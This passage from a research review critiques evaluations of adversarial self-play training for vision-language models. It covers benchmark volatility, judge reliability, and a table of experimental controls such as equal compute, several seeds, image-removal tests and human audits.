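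The scores also swing from round to round. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score on HallusionBench, the test of yes-or-no questions, was 66.9 before training and 80.3, 67.7 and 92.3 after rounds one, two and three. The average of all seven benchmarks was only 0.6 points above the starting score after two rounds and 9.5 points above it after three, so the reported gain depends heavily on when training stops.

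HallusionBench also affects how VisPlay compares with training on human labels. He et al. trained the same models with GRPO on human-written questions and answers, and describe VisPlay as competitive. Without HallusionBench, training on human labels gives scores 1.8 points higher for the smaller model and 5.2 points higher for the larger one.

A judge that is given the correct answer is more reliable than one that must work it out from the picture, so the 18% error rate that Heakl and colleagues found for a model judge shouldn't be applied to benchmark marking. The risk of misjudgment is greater when a model scores the quality of reasoning, as GPT did for Vision-Zero. Wang and colleagues report that GPT's scores showed large improvements in planning and logic. But the replies also grew longer during training, in some cases from about 250 to 400 tokens, and a longer reply can look more thorough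 without being more accurate.

### Controls for a convincing test

To show that adversarial self-play improves a VLM's reasoning about images, an experiment has to rule out the simpler explanations for a higher score.

A comparison of self-play with ordinary training should use equal compute, since more training alone might help. Wang and colleagues trained models with Vision-Zero and ordinary GRPO for 100 iterations each on the same hardware. With InternVL3-8B, Vision-Zero averaged 36.5 on six benchmarks and GRPO averaged 35.2. But an iteration of a multiplayer game involves more replies than an iteration of ordinary GRPO, so equal iterations don't guarantee equal compute.

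Comparison with a frozen generator shows whether updating the generator adds anything. VisPlay's untrained generator is one such control, and it produced much of the gain for the Qwen models. Training only the votes in Vision-Zero is a similar control. A different control would train the generator to write valid and varied questions without rewarding it for the solver's failures. This would separate the benefit of competition from the benefit of better questions. AOT's clean-data control does something similar for edited pictures.

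Several training runs with different random seeds would show how much of a gain is due to chance. Given the differences within DUEL's own tables, this is the most important control for a claim to beat another method by half a point.

An image-removal test repeats the benchmark with the image removed or replaced by an unrelated one. If the trained model gains 2 points both with and without the image, the training probably improved its guessing. Heakl and colleagues withhold the image when they filter training questions, but they don't report an image-removal test on the benchmarks.

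A human audit of the generated tasks shows how many have exactly one correct answer and are correctly labeled. An audit is especially important for DUEL because its labels depend on the generator following instructions.

| Control | DUEL | VisPlay | EvoLMM | Vision-Zero | VQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal compute | No | No | No | Equal iterations | Only between versions of VQS |
| Non-adversarial generator | No | Untrained generator only | No | No | Uses fixed templates throughout |
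| Frozen generator | No | Yes | No | Yes, by training only the votes | Uses fixed templates throughout |
| Several training seeds | No | No | No | No | No |
| Benchmarks without images | No | No | No | No | No |
| Human audit of tasks | No | No, a model checked the labels | No | No, but the program knows the spy | Yes, 500 questions |

The image-removal test takes the least compute of these controls because it requires no new training. Outside researchers could run it themselves on models with public weights, including Vision-Zero's.
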